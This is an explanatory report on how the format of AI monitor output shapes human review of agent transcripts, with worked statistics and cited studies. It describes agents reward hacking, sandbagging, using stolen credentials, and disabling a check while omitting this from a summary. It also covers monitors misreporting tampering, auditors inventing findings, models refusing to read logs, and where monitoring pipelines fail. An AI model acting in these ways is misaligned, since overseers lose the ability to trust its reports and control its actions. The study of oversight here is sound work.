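# How the output format of AI monitors affects human reviewers

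## What a monitor can hand a reviewer, and how to measure the result

An AI monitor is an automated system that checks what another system does and reports anything that looks wrong. AI companies use monitors mainly on agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the agent's written reasoning where it is available, its actions and their results. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to search its own test runs for cheating because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a monitor at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many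 of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

AI monitoring usually ends with a human reviewer, who reads the monitor's report and decides whether the case is a real problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or for human review. The reviewer can dismiss real misbehaviour or accuse a harmless system (or its user) of something that did not happen, and the form of the report affects both mistakes. Doctors, pilots and child-protection workers have used automated warnings for much longer than AI companies have, so much of the evidence on form comes from those fields.

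### One session in four forms

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a failed overnight build. Eighty steps in, it opens a password file it doesn't need for the fix, copies an access key, and uses the key to turn off a check that was blocking its change. Its final summary describes the fix but doesn't mention the key. The transcript doesn't show whether the engineer had allowed this. A monitor reads the transcript and scores how suspicious the session is, and the company can pass the result to a reviewer in at least four ways.

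A *single verdict* gives every session of the week a label, in this case "misbehaviour" for this session and "clear" for thousands of others. A *calibrated score* gives this session 4%, meaning that about 4 in 100 sessions with that score are real problems. A *ranked shortlist* puts the most suspicious sessions first and includes only as many as the reviewer has time to check. This session is number 72 of 100. A *threshold alert* is a message sent only when the score passes a set level. The reviewer gets one for this session and for very few others.

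All four can come from the same number. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a guard for agent actions in which fixed rules decide the clear cases and a language model rates the risk of each doubtful one from 0 to 100. The researchers try different thresholds on that scale and record how many dangerous actions get through and how many safe ones go to a person at each threshold. Sorting the actions by the same ratings would have produced a shortlist.

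Output formats differ in how much information they preserve. A calibrated score keeps the order of the sessions and the distance between them, and it leaves the reviewer to decide where to act. A shortlist keeps only the order. The first session may be almost certainly bad and the second unlikely to be, and a week with no bad sessions produces a list as long as any other. But a shortlist needs no calibration, because any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order gives the same list. A verdict keeps neither order nor distance, so a borderline session and a blatant one get the same label. A threshold alert contains no more information than a verdict, but it has a different effect on review. A verdict of "clear" is advice to someone who is reading the session anyway, whereas a session that triggers no alert generally goes unread.

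Experiments often also include an *evidence-only display* for comparison. The reviewer sees the material the monitor relied on, here the lines in which the agent copies the key, but not the monitor's conclusion or confidence.

### Two bell curves and a cutoff

Such scores are usually described with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and was adopted by psychologists in the 1950s. In this theory, the scores of harmless sessions form one bell curve, and the scores of bad sessions form a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless sessions look odd and some bad ones look ordinary. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). A larger d′ means that the curves overlap less and the monitor is better at telling harmless sessions from bad ones.

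A cutoff is a vertical line through this picture, and the monitor flags everything to its right. The *detection rate* is the share of the bad curve to the right of the line, which is the share of real problems that the monitor flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the harmless curve to the right of the line. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, reports the false-alarm rate and, instead of the detection rate, a miss rate, which is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to identify.

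Two formulas connect these rates to the curves. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the decisions of language models, H is the detection rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The second quantity, the criterion c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the monitor is biased toward not flagging. Moving the cutoff changes H, FA and c but not d′, so a monitor with fewer false alarms may be better or just stricter, and telling which requires both H and FA. The same formulas give d′ and c for a human reviewer's yes-or-no answers.

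Papers on AI monitors more often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the two curves are bell curves of equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(AUROC), so a d′ of 2.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, which would be good by present standards.

### Ten thousand sessions, twenty of them bad

In a week, that monitor might check 10,000 sessions, of which 20 are bad. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real problems, is then 0.2%. If the company accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is 1.645 units above the centre of the harmless curve and 0.855 units below the centre of the bad curve, so 80% of the bad curve lies above the cutoff. The monitor flags 16 of the 20 bad sessions and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cutoff rises to 2.33 units above the harmless centre, and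 57% of the bad curve lies above it.

| What the reviewer receives | Sessions to read | Real problems | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, 5% false-alarm rate | 515 | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| Alerts, 1% false-alarm rate | 111 | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| Shortlist of 100 | 100 | 11 | 89 | 11% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. It follows from the other three quantities, with b for the base rate:

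precision = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × FA)

The looser cutoff flags about five more bad sessions but gives reviewers 404 more transcripts to read. At 15 minutes per transcript, they would spend about 129 hours reading with the looser cutoff and 28 with the stricter one.

The low precision is mostly due to the base rate. When an event is rare, even a detector with excellent scores can produce mostly false alarms, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of AI monitors, uses the term "base-rate fallacy" for people's surprise at this. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave students an alarm with a d′ of 2.6, almost the same as the monitor in the example. Half of the products the students inspected were faulty, and nine in ten alarms were correct. If the same alarm were used on the 10,000 sessions with the same cutoff,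 only about one in 55 alarms would be correct. A person's habits with an alarm that is usually right may not predict their habits with one that is usually wrong.

Tests of AI monitors have the same weakness. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when they set the attack rate at 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on what share of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. The two smooth bell curves behind the table leave out such clusters of attack-like sessions, so its figures probably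 overstate how well a real monitor would perform.

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common rogue runs are. *StepShield* (2026) reports an AI monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Its precision was about 60% on a test set in which 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only one run in 500 were rogue, the same two rates would give a precision of about 3%.

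### When the reviewer's time comes first

The *review budget* is the number of cases that people have time to examine. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines the false-alarm rate. A company can then set the cutoff using only scores on harmless traffic, without knowing how much misuse there is. How much a monitor catches depends heavily on the review budget. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, refitted one detector to review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% and got detection rates of 26%, 44%, 44% and 69%.

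A shortlist and a threshold alert look almost interchangeable in the table, but their results differ when a week has an unusual number of bad sessions. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 sessions are bad instead of 20. The alert at a 1% false-alarm rate still flags 57% of them, but the reviewer has to read 212 sessions instead of 111. The shortlist stays at 100 sessions, about 76 of them bad, and the share of bad sessions that reaches a person drops from 55% to 38%. The alert therefore maintains the detection rate by giving the reviewer more work, while the shortlist fixes the workload and lets the detection rate fall. Neither is obviously right. A reviewer who found 76 bad sessions in a list of 100 would presumably ask for a longer list if the review process allowed it.

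Coarse scores also limit the choice of cutoff. If a monitor gives its top score to 3% of harmless sessions, every cutoff flags either all of those sessions or nothing at all, so the false-alarm rate can't go below 3% unless the monitor stops detecting anything. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the only cutoff that would have blocked strictly fewer than 1% of clean sessions was above every score in the data, so it would have blocked nothing. On a shortlist, when sessions tie for the top score, chance or the sorting routine determines which ones get read.

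*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which deals with wrong answers from language models, proposes ranking outputs for review by the probable damage, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error, as well as by how likely the error is. In its test, this ranking and one based on likelihood alone led to nearly the same exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, though they caught different errors. The advantage of the fuller ranking depended on assumptions about which types of error people could act on.

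### Why an honest score looks low

The calibrated score takes a short derivation. Before anyone looks at a session, the odds that it is bad are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. Now take a particular score x. The height of the harmless curve at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and the height of the bad curve is proportional to exp(−(x − d′)²/2). Divide the second by the first and the x² terms cancel, which leaves the factor by which the score should change the odds:

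posterior odds = prior odds × exp(d′x − d′²/2)

For a session exactly at the 1% cutoff, x is 2.33. The exponent is 2.5 × 2.33 − 3.125, about 2.7, and the factor is about 15. The odds become 15 to 499, a probability of roughly 3%. The precision at that cutoff was higher, at 10%, because it averages over all the sessions beyond the cutoff, including a few far beyond it.

The agent that copied the access key scored 2.5, the centre of the curve for bad sessions, and the formula gives it a probability of being bad of just over 4%. Half of the bad sessions get a lower probability. A session needs a score of about 3.7 to reach 50%, and in a week of 10,000 sessions, about two of the 20 bad ones and one harmless one score that high. A display of accurate probabilities would therefore show most real misbehaviour with figures that look like an all-clear. But 4% is more than twenty times the base rate,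 so a reviewer with 15 minutes to spare should open that transcript.

If half of the sessions had been bad, the same evidence would have given the session at the 1% cutoff a 94% probability of being bad. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written text from human text, uses the general rule that when the base rate changes, an ideal observer shifts the log-odds of every case by the change in the prior log-odds. Going from one in two to one in 500 lowers the natural log-odds by about 6.2. A score calibrated on a test set full of attacks therefore needs this correction before it can be read as a probability in live traffic. The correction requires an estimate of how common misbehaviour is, and companies rarely have a good one. A shortlist doesn't need the correction, because shifting every case equally does not change their order.

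A rating of "suspicion 90/100" is not a probability of 90%. A language model that produces such ratings may still rank sessions well, but nobody knows what frequency a 90 corresponds to until somebody has counted the outcomes. Raw scores can differ widely even between set-ups with similar accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested eight set-ups of the same language model on a harmless task, sorting 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke extracted a score for each answer from the model's probabilities and applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, flagging any answer that scored below 0.99 for review by a person. The rule flagged 0.9% of the answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. Yorke warns that the extracted score is not a calibrated probability of being correct, and in some set-ups it was not the probability of the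 final label either.

Counting outcomes is slow when misbehaviour is rare. Among 100 sessions with a score of 3%, a reviewer should expect three real problems, but finding one or six would not be very surprising. A company would need to review thousands of sessions in that range to tell whether the true rate is 3% or 2%, but its reviewers have little reason to open sessions with such low scores.

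### From flagged to caught

A flagged session is not yet a caught one. For any monitor that passes cases to people, the result is a product of two steps:

share of bad cases caught = share that reaches a reviewer × share that the reviewer then confirms

A change of format can raise one factor and lower the other. Suppose that reviewers with the short pile of 111 alerts recognise 90% of the real problems in it. Together, monitor and reviewers catch 51% of the bad sessions. The long pile of 515 brings 80% of the bad sessions to the reviewers, and it comes out ahead only if they still recognise at least 64% of them after wading through 499 harmless transcripts. Wrong accusations follow the same logic. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless sessions, the short pile leads to two false accusations a week and the long one to ten. (The 90% and the 2% are invented. Measured values for reviewers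 of agent transcripts are scarce.)

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses monitoring that happens after the agent has acted. Companies test this monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the harmful acts of a misaligned AI. GovAI recommends that companies publish both factors, the fraction of these attacks that reaches human review and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. It found that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the attacks but not how many survived the later filters. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

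The first factor can itself depend on several filters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If four such filters ran in sequence and each passed on 90% of the real cases it received, 66% would reach a person. When a radiologist reads every scan, the first factor is 100%, and the result depends entirely on how the monitor's report affects the reading.

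The two factors may also depend on each other. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested 814 volunteers on face recognition and found that their ability to spot an algorithm's false matches depended on the algorithm and on how strict its security setting was. This is probably because a strict setting removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs that really do look alike. If agent monitors behave the same way, which is a guess, a short list of alerts would contain the harmless sessions that are hardest to clear, and testing reviewers on a random sample would not predict the second factor.

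### What the report does to the reviewer's judgment

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to move toward a value or label seen beforehand. A reviewer who would have rated the copied-key session 40 out of 100 on their own might rate it 70 after seeing the monitor's score of 90. Some movement is sensible because a good monitor's report is evidence, and signal detection theory can be used to calculate how far the reviewer should shift their own cutoff. Anchoring becomes a problem when it moves the reviewer further than the monitor's accuracy warrants. All four formats can act as anchors, including a shortlist, where a session's position suggests how suspicious it is.

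*Over-reliance* means following the machine when it is wrong and one would have done better alone. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the machine when it is right. Researchers also use "over-reliance" for an attitude. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes it as an uncritical dependence that leads people to overestimate a system's competence, and connects it with pilots whose equipment almost never fails. Behaviour is easier to measure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's first decision differs from the machine's recommendation, and computes how often the person accepts correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. Someone who always gives way scores 100% on both rates and someone who never does scores zero, so only a gap between the rates shows that the person can tell good advice from bad. The formula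 for d′ turns that gap into a single number.

Alarm research also distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which is relaxing when there is none. (This "reliance" is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", which covers both alarms and silences.) Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, credit the distinction to Meyer and explain why the two tend to move in opposite directions. Lowering an alarm's cutoff produces more false alarms, so people respond less readily to each alarm, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. It also makes the system miss less, so people have better grounds to trust its silence. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both as shifts in a person's own criterion, compared with working unaided. Compliance is how far the criterion drops when the alarm shows red, and reliance is how far it rises when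 the alarm shows green. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours compliance and reliance because both are observable and neither requires a theory of what the person feels about the machine.

The cry-wolf effect is common but does not always occur. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* lists some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance changed little. In one of its own experiments, participants ignored the warning cues whether or not the system was fairly reliable.

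Misplaced reliance is the harder of the two to notice. In the example, the 1% cutoff leaves 9,889 sessions unflagged, nine of them bad. A company that treats all of those sessions as harmless will be right more than 99.9% of the time, so experience will almost never correct the habit, even though those sessions contain nearly half of the week's misbehaviour. Reviewers see false alarms every day. A reviewer who has just closed thirty of them has good reason to read the next transcript faster, and people may also be worse at finding what they are looking for when it is rare.

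## Reviewing AI agent transcripts that a model has flagged

By the time a person reviews an AI agent's finished run, another AI model has usually read the transcript. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to check the actions and written reasoning of another. The monitor flags or scores each transcript, later filters discard some of the flags, and people judge the rest. (Approving an agent's commands while it is still working is a different job.)

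*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is a small public example of reviewing flagged transcripts. The researchers wrote a rubric for each type of misbehaviour, with a definition, a procedure for deciding whether to flag a transcript, worked examples and a threshold for calling a case "severe". The monitor could also mark a transcript as a "tough call". The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random runs, read cases the monitor rated severe, and rewrote the rubrics where they disagreed with it. A second model then sceptically checked the flagged cases. A reviewer who sees a case after this check knows that two models agreed on it, and will probably find that harder to dispute than one model's label.

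CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search. Its staff preferred extra false alarms to missing a whole type of cheating, and they could narrow the criteria later. They also had the models identify suspicious messages by number so that a person could go straight to the evidence.

### What companies publish about their pipelines

Outsiders know little about how well this works inside AI companies. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about after-the-fact monitoring of their internal agents, and neither gave the figures needed to calculate the two-step product. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the test attacks a company plants, later filters drop a fifth of those flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 70% of the rest. The company could truthfully publish the 95% figure even though the whole pipeline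 would catch only 53% of the attacks.

GovAI also recommends that companies report what fraction of their models' output they monitor for each type of deployment. If the monitor in this example read only 80% of the output, the overall figure would drop to 43%. GovAI further recommends publishing the time between an attack and its detection. The output format affects this time, because an alert can go out as soon as the monitor has read the transcript, whereas a weekly shortlist may add days.

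GovAI points out that planted attacks are only informative if they resemble real ones. If most of the alerts in a queue come from planted attacks, reviewers also learn that alerts are usually right, and they may escalate more readily than they would in a queue of mostly false alarms.

Reviewers sometimes reject correct warnings. *Agents and AI Security* (2026), from the academic research group MINT Lab, reports that automated checks and reviews at Anthropic flagged faults, such as broken tasks or openings for cheating, in more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its models. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in training. A published flag rate would not reveal this under-reliance.

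### Agents that cheat and agents that hold back

The best public test material is *MALT* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The dataset contains 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks and concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a task or its environment in an unintended way to get a good score. One agent had to make a training script run faster and submitted a link to the untrained model instead of training anything. *Sandbagging* means underperforming on purpose, for example by making planned mistakes to look like a weaker model.

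People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 of them harmless. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless too, with an estimated error rate of 6%. The collection has 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, but the sandbagging examples come mostly from a model that METR had instructed to sandbag. A second model then edited mentions of those instructions out of the reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, that real sandbagging could be far subtler, and that the mix of labels doesn't show how common either behaviour is.

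METR's monitor reads a transcript in chunks, each of which repeats the first five messages for context, and returns a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR set the cutoff at a 5% false-alarm rate because that was roughly what its researchers had time to check during an evaluation. At that cutoff, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference for reward hacking, which has to appear in the agent's code or output, but it made sandbagging harder to detect, because sandbagging may leave no other trace.

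Hall and Thompson (October 2026) reran METR's test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of METR's original models and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the logs. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged to keep the results comparable. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking, which was an improvement on the year before, and around 80% of the sandbagging, which was hardly any change.

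Hall and Thompson paid particular attention to false alarms at scale. A 5% false-alarm rate produces 50,000 false alarms per million harmless runs. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. OpenAI's monitor raised at most about one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs, so it must have used a much stricter cutoff for those alerts. Detection rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate are a poor guide to what a monitor would catch at that cutoff. METR saw "significant room for improvement" where reviewers can accept very few false alarms.

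### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but that they look extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The reason is that errors on individual runs can be corrected for in a total. The share of runs that a monitor flags, f, mixes true and false alarms:

f = b × H + (1 − b) × FA

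Solving for the base rate b gives

b = (f − FA) / (H − FA)

If a monitor has METR's figures for reward hacking, an 87% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and it flags 13.2% of all runs, the estimated base rate of reward hacking is (0.132 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05), or 10%. Reviewers can make this estimate without reading any transcripts or accusing a particular agent.

The method works only when misbehaviour is fairly common. At a base rate of 0.2%, the same monitor would flag 5.16% of runs, compared with 5% if there were no misbehaviour. A false-alarm rate measured on 1,000 harmless runs, about the number that people confirmed in MALT, has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, more than four times that 0.16-point difference. The false-alarm rate also changes with the kind of work the agents do, as Abbasi and colleagues found for attack-like sessions. For rare misbehaviour, a company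 would have to go back to having people read flagged runs.

### Where a suspicion score comes from

A language model writes text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. For a monitor, the text so far consists of its instructions, the transcript and anything it has already written. The monitor produces a score the same way it produces any other word, and both its training and the wording of the prompt influence the number. It does not count how many earlier runs with a score of 8 turned out to be bad.

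A monitor's score may serve only to rank transcripts, even when the prompt calls it a probability. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor gives each transcript a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that someone should flag it. METR set the cutoff at the score that 5% of innocent runs would exceed, rather than at 0.5, and this rule depends only on the order of the scores.

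On MALT, monitors rarely gave scores between the two ends of the scale. This produces ties on a shortlist, and it also means that many of the missed transcripts probably scored well below the cutoff. For example, one agent, asked to make a program run faster, slowed down the clock that the scoring script relied on. The monitor gave that run a score of 0, so a looser cutoff would not have caught it, and a ranked list would have put it at the bottom.

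CAISI gets a finer-grained score by combining several AI reviewers. Five models that each answer yes or no can produce six different totals, and an occasional mistake by one model matters less. The total still isn't a probability, because the models may make the same mistakes, in which case four votes out of five would be weaker evidence than they seem.

To find out how often runs with a given score have real problems, a company has to group the runs by score range, have people read a random sample from each range, including the low ones, and count the problems they find. It would have to do this again whenever the monitor, prompt or type of work changed. A shortlist avoids this work. Studies on containing untrusted models often take this approach, assuming a fixed number of human audits that go to the highest-scoring outputs.

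### A thousand pages of analysis

A monitor can also write its report as prose. METR's monitor gives a short reason with each score, which METR's researchers found useful for context. The reason can be wrong in the same way as the score. For the agent that slowed the clock, the monitor wrote that the agent had improved its program "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". A reviewer who read only this would have seen tampering with the timing explicitly ruled out, although that was what the agent had done.

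The investigators in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) received mostly prose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents looked for patterns, picked out a few snippets for people to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages.

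The investigators tried to check this work by hand. The snippets made little sense without a lot of context, and the analyses were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR acknowledges that its staff had to defer to the analysis agents "to a substantial extent". Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

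GPT-5.6 Sol also often described events from the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious. METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it reported that the first analysis might have overstated the concern because the agent under review had approval from "the board", which turned out to mean the other participating agents. Both analyses came from the same model, so the second was hardly independent.

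A written analysis can anchor a reviewer just as a verdict can, perhaps more strongly. For example, a summary of the transcript in which the coding agent copied an access key might read, "The agent used an available credential to get past a check that was blocking the fix," or, "The agent took a key it did not need and switched off a safety check." Both fit the transcript, but a reviewer who starts from the first will probably expect routine work, if they open the transcript at all. The summary's choice of events and words has already settled much of the reviewer's judgment, and there is no number to discount, as there is with a score of 4% or 90%.

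Spot checks only partly correct this. If the monitor also chooses the snippets, a reviewer can check whether a quotation is accurate but not whether the transcript contains a more damning passage. Reading some transcripts at random would help, though even that is a large job when runs are several million tokens long.

*How good are slop-vestigators* compares a report by human researchers with reports that AI models wrote from the logs of an incident in which a swarm of agents used a wiki as a message board. The best model averaged 51.5% on a score that combined coverage of 38 findings with the quality of the summary. GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points when its word limit was 5,000 instead of 3,000, so it had left facts out of the shorter report that it was able to uncover. The logs were wiki records rather than agent transcripts, and the human report was the only standard,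 so a correct finding that the humans had missed would have earned no credit.

Written analyses can err towards alarm as well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include harmless models in the training to keep false accusations rare. A developer that rewards its monitor for interesting reports may therefore get reports of problems that don't exist.

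### Reviewers with AI-written audits in hand

The most direct measurement of how people perform with such material is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026). A human expert played a misaligned AI researcher, completing ten research projects honestly and producing twelve sabotaged versions, in which deliberate flaws led to a wrong conclusion. Then 25 people with varying experience of AI research did 104 audits of the records, with up to 90 minutes of active work for each. They could rerun code and use AI assistants, and they received two AI-written audits of every project.

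The auditors did little better than guessing. Their AUROC was 0.59, with an uncertainty interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. At a threshold of 54% confidence, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. Reviewers who did the same with the 111 alerts in the copied-key example would confirm about six of the 11 real problems and make 31 false accusations. That comparison is too harsh in some ways. Expert sabotage of research is much harder to recognise than a copied key, and the auditors had reason to be suspicious because they knew that half of the projects were sabotaged. The researchers calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits with a confidence of 50% or more would involve sabotage.

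The human auditors were given AI-written audits, but in at least one case none of them reported, even in part, a flaw that those audits fully identified. The audits listed that flaw among other claims that were wrong or less important. A single flaw is weak evidence, and the study had no group that worked without the AI audits, so it can't show whether the audits helped or hurt overall.

Some monitors may already be better judges than the people who check them. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and unable to run experiments, had an AUROC of 0.73, which was above the human result, though the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. If the difference is real, letting reviewers overrule the monitor will sometimes make the outcome worse, and a company would need to know in which kinds of case human review helps. People did find one flaw that no AI auditor found.

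Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents at work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. How often they detected defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

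### Experiments on the form of the report

No published experiment appears to have shown reviewers the same transcripts of misbehaving agents while varying the format of the monitor's report. The closest work, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary mistakes rather than misbehavior. It reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants.

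In the initial study, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, and missed small but important errors. One participant believed the log's statement that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. In the next study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable. This fits the worry about narrative summaries, because a narrative of a run mostly describes its process.

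The final study tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, though with so few participants a moderate gain could have gone undetected. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that evaluated the display only by reviewers' speed and confidence would therefore have considered it a clear success.

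Some tools leave out the verdict. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes one that compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same test, and points the reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. It can also suggest an order for reviewing those actions, but the reviewer decides whether they are a problem. The tool is meant to help find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to describe. When agents on a coding test looked up the solution in the project's history, an AI judge called it "a routine investigation step" until the researchers told it what the problem was.

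On three sets of transcripts, the suggested order put a confirmed problem within about the first four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 for random sampling. These figures come from a program that checked each action against fixed rules, so they measure how soon a reviewer would see a bad action but not whether the reviewer would recognise it. Zhong and colleagues did find the problems themselves in under ten minutes each, but they had built the tool.

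The missing experiment would take a lot of reviewer time. To detect a rise in reviewers' detection rate from 60% to 70% by the usual statistical standards, researchers need roughly 350 readings of bad transcripts for each format. If one flagged transcript in ten is bad, that means 3,500 readings per format, or about 3,500 hours for four formats at 15 minutes per reading. Making half of the transcripts bad would cut this to 700 hours, but then half of the monitor's flags would be correct, a rate that few reviewers of real agents can expect.

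## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. The agent's software shows the user a *permission prompt* with the proposed command, which the user can approve or refuse. In the copied-key session, a prompt could have let the engineer stop the agent before it opened the password file, whereas someone who reads the transcript afterwards can only find out what happened. But the engineer would also have had to answer prompts for many of the harmless steps before that one.

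A basic permission prompt contains no assessment from a monitor, so it presents a command that deletes a temporary file the same way as one that deletes a database. The baseline for any monitor that checks commands before they run is therefore how well people do with these prompts alone. A verdict, score or alert is worth adding if it helps people stop more dangerous commands than they would with the basic prompt, or as many with less work.

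Most approval prompts give reviewers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in current products is a raw command on a single line. The command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 user reports behind that paper, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved automatic approval. Some users switch on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

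### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of permission prompts. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode is an automated check that replaces most of its prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each command.

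The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Both blocked 137 of the same commands. The classifier also blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

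Having a tester review every command that the classifier allowed would have added very little, raising the number blocked from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to catch, but six cases are too few to be sure.

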